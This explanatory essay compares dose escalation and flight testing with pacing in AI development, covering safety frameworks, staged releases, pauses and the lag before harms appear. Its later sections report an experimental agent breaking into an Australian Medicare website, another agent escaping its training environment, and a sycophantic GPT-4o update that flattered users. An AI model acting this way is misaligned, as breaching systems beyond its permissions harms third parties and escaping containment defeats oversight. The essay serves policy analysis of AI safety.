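A test programme can run long for reasons other than small steps. The Boeing 777-9 airliner first flew in 2020, and its testing will now continue into 2027, according to Dexter (2026) in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*. *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributes the latest delay to the aircraft's engines, which still lack approval. Larger steps in the flight tests would not remove that delay.

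### When smaller steps add risk

Smaller steps also expose more people to doses that are somewhat harmful. Suppose that a trial starts far below the harmful range, treats three patients at each dose, reaches a dose with a 20% risk and then goes up once more before it stops. Under the dose-response model used earlier, the average number of patients harmed is:

| Steepness | Size of each step | Harmed at the last dose | Harmed in the whole trial |
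|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 2 | Doubling | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| *h* = 2 | 33% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| *h* = 6 | Doubling | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| *h* = 6 | 33% | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The smaller steps spare about one patient when the curve is steep but none when it is shallow, because the trial then spends more time at doses with a moderate risk. In the shallow case they may harm more people than the table suggests, since the last dose has a risk of only 31% and the 3+3 rule would escalate past it almost half the time.

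Small steps may still be the better choice when the curve is shallow, because a reaction to a much higher dose is often more severe. But investigators should not assume that small steps will hurt fewer people.

Flight testing has a more direct version of this problem, because each flight involves a takeoff, a landing and the chance of an unrelated failure. Suppose that doubling the number of steps halves the risk of going dangerously past a limit. If the team takes *n* steps and makes one flight for each, then

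total risk = *A*/*n* + *bn*,

where *A* is the risk of covering the whole range in one step and *b* is the ordinary risk of a flight. The total is lowest when *n* is the square root of *A*/*b*. If *A* is 1% and *b* is 1 in 10,000, the best number of steps is 10, with a total risk of 0.2%. Taking 40 steps would more than double the total risk, to about 0.43%, almost all of it from the extra flights.

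Nobody knows *A* for a new aircraft, and *b* is hard to measure. Even the F-35's 9,200 flights without a mishap are compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 3,100 per flight. But the formula shows that clearing points from the control room can improve safety as well as save money. If the team clears seven points per flight, each step carries a seventh of the risk of a flight. The best number of steps rises from 10 to about 26, and the total risk falls from 0.2% to less than 0.08%.

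## Steps and waiting periods in AI development

Doses and airspeeds have units, so testers can calculate how large the next step will be before they take it. AI developers have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model might be. They can also raise the hazard in several ways at once, by training a larger model, making an existing one more capable, or giving more people access.

### What counts as a step

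Larger training runs are the easiest steps to measure. Safety frameworks have usually measured them in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms. If a company triples its computation and its new algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The company can estimate this before training starts, just as investigators know a dose before anyone takes it.

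But a model can improve a lot after the main training run. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Judged by pretraining alone, o3 was hardly a step up from GPT-4o, but it scored 149 for capability against GPT-4o's 127, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

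Wider access exposes more people to the same model, so it is more like enlarging a cohort than raising the dose. It can still reveal new dangers, because some of the new users will try things that nobody has tried. Access begins before release, when a company's own staff start using the model.

### The first safety frameworks

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three leading developers published rules for how often they would test their models for dangerous capabilities:

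| Company | Date of first framework | Test after effective compute rises by | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining. The time limits were meant to catch improvements that a count of training computation might miss.

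The multiples limited how far a company could train without testing, but not how large its next model could be. Under Anthropic's rule, a model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one had to be tested at 4, 16 and 64 times, and training could continue as long as it passed each test.

A fourfold interval is safe only if it would take more than a fourfold increase to make a model that passes the tests dangerous. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, which would leave a margin of 1.5 at the next test, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. Without a known buffer, nobody could tell whether four was a small enough multiple. Drug investigators face the same problem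 when they do not know how steeply harm rises with the dose.

Anthropic also lengthened the time between rounds of tests from three months to six in 2024. It had finished one round three days late and found that the extra days had improved the tests. It concluded that a three-month schedule made teams spend their time running tests frequently instead of improving them. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and omitting them can make a model look weaker than it is.

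That is a fair reason to wait longer between tests, but the company could have developed its models more slowly in the meantime. The wording also became looser. The new policy said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen fourfold. A critic argued in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that a plain commitment to test at least every six months would have been better.

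### The rules in late 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer contains a multiple of effective compute. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

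These are deadlines for publishing, not waiting periods like those between cohorts in a drug trial. Anthropic's staff can already be using a riskier model when the 30 days begin. In the next risk report, Anthropic must then reconsider whether such decisions still seem reasonable, much as reviewers in a drug trial look again at earlier cohorts.

The policy does require delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic reasons that if only the careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument, because the public faces the combined risk from all the companies.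 But if every company reasons this way, the wait disappears in a close race, which is when the companies are moving fastest.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also dropped their multiples when they revised their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework covers each new frontier model the company plans to release, and Google DeepMind's calls for regular tests of its most powerful models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two kinds of interval. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, based for example on time, training computation or the number of users. They also agree to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code resembles the European guideline on first-in-human trials, under which sponsors should justify their own step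 sizes and intervals, but a drug sponsor needs a regulator's permission to begin.

### When progress speeds up

A calendar interval limits the size of a step only if progress stays at about the same speed. Anthropic's policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute in a year. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold rise. The table shows how soon each of the original multiples would call for a new test:

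| Rise in effective compute | At 9 times a year | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

With tests every six months, effective compute would triple between tests at the normal rate and rise ninefold at the doubled rate. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the six-month limit would have come first at the normal rate, but at the doubled rate compute would have reached the fourfold limit sooner. The fourfold limit would therefore have shortened the interval automatically. Anthropic replaced it with a promise to analyse any "significantly more capable" model, which can shorten the interval only if the company recognises that a model qualifies.

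Step size was an open question in AI development by late 2026. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If progress doubled in speed, Anthropic would have to publish reports every three months, instead of every six, to keep the steps between them the same size. Anthropic's policy allows this but does not require it.

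Anthropic's policy has a threshold for acceleration, which the company can meet by observing or expecting a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. In a securities filing later that month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold makes an outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models, but does not shorten the interval between reports.

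The reports may also be out of date when they are published, since they can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. At the longest interval, the newest report could be about seven months out of date when the next one appears. Effective compute would rise 3.6-fold in that time at the normal rate and 13-fold at the doubled rate. Separate analyses of individual models should provide some of the missing information.

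METR (2026) had raised a related objection in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research. It thought the report's argument left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Such a speedup can make a schedule based on time too slow well before full automation.

OpenAI's figures suggest an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code from the company's own codebase. Their pretraining loss, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The loss used to fall by about 0.011 in six months and now falls by about 0.078. To keep each step at 0.011, OpenAI would have to test a new model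 about every 26 days.

That calculation is too simple to set a schedule. The faster trend covers less than a year, and nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to the danger. Danger could also rise unevenly. In 2024 Anthropic thought the missing buffer mattered little because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, even the old step may be too large.

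More frequent testing would also bring back the rushed tests that Anthropic complained about in 2024. The alternative is to give the tests enough time and slow development until they are finished, as in drug trials.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt to build up to a full release in steps. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It therefore published the smallest of four versions first:

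| Release | Parameters | Ratio to previous version |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 2.9 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 2.2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The steps shrank much as they do in a dose-escalation trial. The full model came out about nine months after the first version.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, including discussion on online forums, and worked with outside researchers. One group asked people to rate how credible they found the text, and the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. Other researchers studied whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and how well software could detect the model's output.

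OpenAI said that the small increase in credibility made it more inclined to take the last step and release the largest model, and it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Because no serious harm appeared at any stage, the GPT-2 release does not show whether three months would have been long enough to notice such harm, or whether OpenAI would have stopped after noticing it.

OpenAI also could not reverse a step, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. It did not fully control the pace either. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the largest version, two other researchers published their own copy of a model that size.

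With GPT-3, OpenAI staged access instead of model size. From June 2020, people could use the model only through OpenAI's service, and most had to join a waiting list. The company ended the waiting list in November 2021, after about 17 months, and said that progress on safeguards had made this possible. Staged access can be reversed, because a developer that keeps the model on its own computers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model.

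### Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

Some developers were again limiting access to their strongest models in 2026. Google, for example, at first released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Such a release is a little like sentinel dosing, because a small group is exposed to the hazard before everyone else.

The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in a million would try to do something catastrophic with a model. A restricted release to 10,000 people chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million people would include about 100. Selecting trustworthy users lowers the chance further. This makes the restricted phase safer, but it also means that the phase provides little evidence about misuse after a wider release. The phase is more useful for finding faults that any user might run into and for giving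 defenders time to prepare.

Developers have also stopped between steps. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

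A pause in release limits how many people can use a model, but not necessarily how capable the next one becomes. OpenAI went further in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is the clearest case here of a finding at one stage delaying the next. It resembles a stopping rule in a drug trial, except that OpenAI decided on it after the agent escaped, not in advance.

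### Limits that depend on safeguards

A developer could also wait until it has shown that the next step is safe, instead of waiting for a fixed period. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers could pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

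They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to hold to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, explains that each limit would stand until developers understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them.

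This is closer to a drug trial than a fixed reporting schedule is, because the length of the wait depends on the evidence. But neither proposal specifies the first limit or the size of the steps between limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what developers have agreed so far, but it is too harsh on the proposal, since a limit would slow development if developers kept to it and the safeguards took time.

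Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay below the limit and still take a large step in capability, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. A limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

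Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how large those steps might be. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models overall. A year under a fixed limit might therefore still produce about six months of ordinary progress, with a plausible range of four to nine months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, and the estimate could be too low if a limit led those companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

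A limit can also make the next step larger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and could use them all at once when it rose. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company that waits two years can take a ninefold step without extra hardware. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would provide more time, but they would prefer to limit progress in algorithms as well. Raising the limit a little at a time, with a new demonstration of safety at each increase, would also divide the jump into smaller steps.

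### Frequent small releases

The same build-up happens when a company keeps improving its models but does not release them. The public then gets several steps of progress in one day. This is one of the better arguments for frequent small releases, which OpenAI has favoured for years. Each new model differs only a little from the last, so users and institutions have less to adjust to at once. Real use also reveals problems that developers' own tests miss. If something goes wrong soon after a small change, developers have a better chance of finding the cause and can often go back to the previous model.

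All of these benefits except gradual adjustment depend on harm appearing before the next release. If a company releases a model every month and a harm takes just over five months to appear, five more models will be out by then. As with doses, smaller steps at the same average pace do not reduce this overshoot. It will also be harder to tell which model caused the harm, because people will have used several.

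Small releases therefore work best for faults that show up within days, such as a filter that users can easily get around. For slower harms, a developer would have to delay some releases. It could keep issuing small updates, for example, but hold back any model much more capable than the last until the earlier model had been in wide use for a set time. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the EU code sets such a minimum time.

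## The lag between releasing an AI model and seeing its harms

A minimum time between releases would have to be longer than the time AI harms take to come to light. That delay has four parts. First, somebody has to misuse the model, or it has to fail badly. Somebody then has to notice, tell the people affected or the public, and persuade others that the model was the cause. Each part can take from hours to years, and shortening one does little to shorten the others.

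### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

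Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the release, and removal another two. The fault was easy to notice because so many people could see it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who all got the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release reached this many people in two days, a pace that would probably concern a drug regulator.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test measured approval, and people often enjoy flattery, so the harm looked like a benefit. A bigger test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

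OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May. It thought several changes that had each looked like an improvement had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called this an early assessment, but it didn't need to be right about the cause to restore the old version.

The three-day lag applies only to the visible fault. OpenAI also mentioned emotional over-reliance and mental health, and someone may rely on a chatbot for months before coming to harm. Lawsuits show how slowly such cases can emerge. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI 137 days later, on 26 August, and the company denied responsibility.

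The April update cannot have contributed, because he died two weeks before it. GPT-4o had been out for 11 months when he died, and OpenAI made five major updates to its behaviour in about a year. Even people who agree that a chatbot contributed to a death may be unable to say which version did.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent did its damage within hours, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing but never meant to release. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, one of its tasks was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics, ran commands and retrieved internal files.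 OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government released to parliament. Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) covers the public announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
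|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 23 September (US time) | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

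OpenAI could have found the breach much sooner from its records of what the agent did, but it reviewed them only after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with the Gulfstream G650, the data already existed for most of the delay before detection, but nobody had examined it properly.

Ordinary testing might miss such behaviour because it covers far fewer runs than the review, which covered billions. If an agent breaks into a website once in every 100 million runs, a test of a million runs has about a 1% chance of catching it.

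OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

The details also changed after disclosure. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords. According to Gibson's account, OpenAI's public statement 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early reports are useful, but they are a poor basis for judging how serious an incident was.

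Limiting the release would not have prevented any of this. For agents, the lag before harm appears can start during training, as soon as a developer connects the model to the internet.

### Harms that appear in statistics

Some harms are hard to see in any single case. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The warning came up to 12 weeks after the rise began.

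Japan had an earlier sign because its privacy regulator collects reports of data breaches. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The jump is large enough to see without careful statistics, but it does not show how many attackers used AI.

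It is also unclear which release to count from. Many of the attackers in the British report used cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. An old model can become more dangerous when someone builds a better tool around it, so the first part of the lag may have no fixed starting point.

The effect on young people's jobs is even harder to establish. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years later the evidence still conflicted. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

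These findings could all be correct, since countries differ and hiring can fall well before employment does. But the Canadian result points to the difficulty of isolating AI's effect. A weak economy can also stop companies from hiring beginners, and no country went without AI after 2022 to serve as a comparison.

### How many models come out during the lag

The four cases differ most in how long it took to detect the harm and agree on its cause:

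| Case | Release to harm | Harm to detection | Detection to disclosure | Disclosure to agreement on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Almost none | 2–3 days | 5 days at most | Little open dispute |
| Medicare breach | Never released | 54 days | 29 days to the agency, 42 to the public | 5 days to confirm the flaw, though details changed later |
| AI-assisted attacks | Unknown | Up to 12 weeks, including disclosure | – | AI's share still unclear |
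| Young people's jobs | Unknown | Years | – | Disputed after 4 years |

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, or about one every two weeks. The major updates to GPT-4o came about every ten weeks. Dividing the lag by the interval, as for doses, gives the number of further releases before a harm comes to light:

| Lag | One release every 2 weeks | Every 10 weeks | Every 6 months |
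|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (sycophancy noticed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 96 days (Medicare breach made public) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 137 days (from Adam Raine's death to the lawsuit) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 years (jobs, still disputed) | 104 | 20 | 8 |

These numbers overstate the overshoot because some new models are mainly cheaper rather than more capable. They also leave out models that companies use only internally. A six-month wait would still have been long enough to cover the second and third lags in the table, but no wait that a company is likely to accept would settle the argument about jobs.

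### Drugs after approval

Drug harms often come to light much later than this, despite years of trials. Downing, Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% had at least one safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

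One reason is that most trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's report on the study. Trials that small can easily miss a rare danger, as with Elevidys. Doctors then have to see enough cases in ordinary practice to suspect the drug.

The 4.2 years run from approval to official action, so they include several parts of the lag. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* distinguishes two of them. Among drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn in at least one country, the median time from launch to the first report of an adverse reaction was four years, and the median time from launch to the first withdrawal was ten years. The difference between these medians is not exactly the median time from report to withdrawal, but regulators and companies seem to have taken several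 years to act after the first report. Both delays were shorter for newer drugs.

Safety actions came sooner for a more recent group of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the shorter median does not show that detection has become twice as fast.

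A safety warning about a drug is still useful 4.2 years after release because patients are taking the same pill as on the first day. If a harm from GPT-4o took that long to find, many later models would have replaced it by then, and researchers would have to work out whether the newer models had the same problem.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug investigators know who took the drug and how much, but a count of AI users doesn't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month from someone who talks to it for hours every night. The people harmed may not be users, and a developer that monitors only its own customers will miss them. Services Australia had no OpenAI account that staff could check for complaints, and a worker can lose a job to AI without ever using a chatbot.

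Most sizable drug trials also have a comparison group. AI developers could often create one by giving an update to a random share of their users first. With enough users, they could detect effects so small that few drug trials would find them. Suppose a certain kind of crisis normally appears in the conversations of 100 users per million each month, and an update raises this to 110. With a million people in each group, chance variation would easily hide the difference. With 50 million in each, the company would see about 5,500 cases instead of 5,000, a difference far too large to be chance.

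Comparing random groups of users works only for harms that show up in the company's own data, and only if somebody measures the right thing. OpenAI tested the sycophantic update against a comparison group but judged the result largely by what users liked. This method also reveals little about effects that spread beyond users, such as misinformation or job losses.

Once people agree that something is wrong, developers can change or replace an AI model faster than manufacturers can withdraw a drug. OpenAI changed its model's instructions overnight and replaced the model within about two days, whereas withdrawing a drug means reaching doctors, pharmacies and patients. But developers cannot take back open models, and replacing a model does not undo harm that has already happened.

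Aircraft makers test for metal fatigue by ageing one airframe ahead of the fleet, but this test cannot speed up corrosion. Similarly, an AI developer can run millions of simulated conversations before release, which may reveal rare faults, but it cannot speed up the year over which a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot, or the time employers take to reorganise their work.

### Models of how fast to adopt AI

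Economists have asked how quickly a society should adopt AI if the harms become clear only gradually. Two of the main models imply nearly opposite answers because they are based on different assumptions about how society learns of those harms.

#### Learning from time alone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster arrives after a random delay, the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, and some sectors can no longer switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

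extra output now > *p* × *λ* × *η* × *loss*,

where *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and *loss* is the value of everything it would lose from then on.

Each year without a disaster lowers *p*. The formula is the same as Liski and Salanié's for the legacy of the past, but with time measured in decades instead of weeks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *p* starts at 20% and the average delay is 20 years, so *p* falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

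A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly, because the potential damage grows along with the technology. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding a permanent loss. With these numbers, the first sectors switch after about 9 years if the technology improves quickly and about 18 if it improves slowly, but the last sectors switch later if it improves quickly. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

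The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first, whereas AI is already useful in many jobs. The slower case also depends heavily on a growth rate of 3.8%, which is very close to the model's 4% discount rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that society might learn more by trying it in a few sectors. They also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Possible remedies are to tax its use or to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

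#### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses that assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI in that period.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table gives the best level of use in the first period. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering the harm however many people use AI:

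| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning in the laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, AI's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. But if people can stop using it, one period of full use is still worth the risk because it shows whether to continue. This holds up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% when nobody can learn anything. (The formula in the 2024 manuscript gives 61% instead of 39%, apparently because of a sign error. The figures here come directly from the costs and benefits it describes.) If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be safe should limit its use somewhat, and a mildly pessimistic planner should still try it on part of the economy. If a laboratory can find the harm,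 both should wait for the laboratory's results.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, explains why Gans favours learning from use. Misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without releasing the technology. This is a good argument, because no laboratory test could have settled the dispute over jobs.

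But the model assumes that the harm comes to light before the next decision. In a version with three periods, where full use still reveals any harm by the end of the first, trying AI is worthwhile up to a 47% chance of harm. If the harm comes to light one period later, the limit falls to 32% when people keep using AI in the meantime, and to 38% when they stop and wait for the result. A long lag therefore weakens the case for rapid adoption, and waiting after a step partly offsets this.

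The sycophantic update fits Gans' reversible case well, because wide use revealed the fault in days and OpenAI could undo it. The breach in Australia fits neither model, because OpenAI learned of it by searching its records, which it could have done at any point, and not through the passage of time or wider use. The effect on jobs is the hardest case, because people can learn about it only through years of use, and employers may not go back to their old ways of working.

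In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. This advice fits his case where AI adoption is irreversible better than the one where it is reversible, in which the best choice is to adopt AI fully or not at all. Small experiments would also provide the comparison group that is usually missing, but they are harder to arrange when a company can offer a new model to the whole world in a day.

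### Shortening the lag

Most proposals address the time between detection and disclosure. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so it has agreed to consider a rule but not yet to adopt one. The government also plans a safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

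The European Union's code of practice already commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI had followed that schedule in Australia, its email would have arrived on 17 August, 59 days after the agent broke in, instead of on 10 September, 83 days after. That would have shortened the delay by 24 days, but most of it would have remained because the five days begin only when the developer becomes aware of the problem.

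This kind of deadline may discourage companies from looking, since a company has nothing to report if it doesn't read its records. Regulators could avoid this by also requiring developers to review what their agents do within a set time. If OpenAI had checked each run within a week and reported within five days, the agency would have known within 12 days. People could not read billions of runs in a week, so such a rule would depend on automated monitoring good enough to pick out the few that matter. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and added network restrictions.

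Governments also have to be ready to receive the reports. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), therefore covers how agencies share information and escalate warnings as well as what developers should report. A dedicated contact on duty at all hours would be a cheap first step.

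In 2025, OpenAI promised to test its chatbots for sycophancy before each launch, to block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour even when the measured results look good, and in some cases to add an early trial with volunteers. These steps should catch more visible faults, but a trial lasting a few weeks would still miss a harm that takes months to appear. To find such harms, a developer could keep a small random group of users on the previous model for six months or a year and compare them with users on the new one. The developer would have to pay to keep the old model running, and could not do this if the old model had a known danger.

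Reporting deadlines would not reveal how AI affects jobs, because no company knows the answer. Researchers mostly have to guess how exposed an occupation is from the tasks it involves. If developers published how much people in each occupation use their models, statisticians could compare employers who adopted AI early with similar ones who adopted it late. That might shorten the wait for an answer from many years to a few, which is still much longer than the time between model releases.
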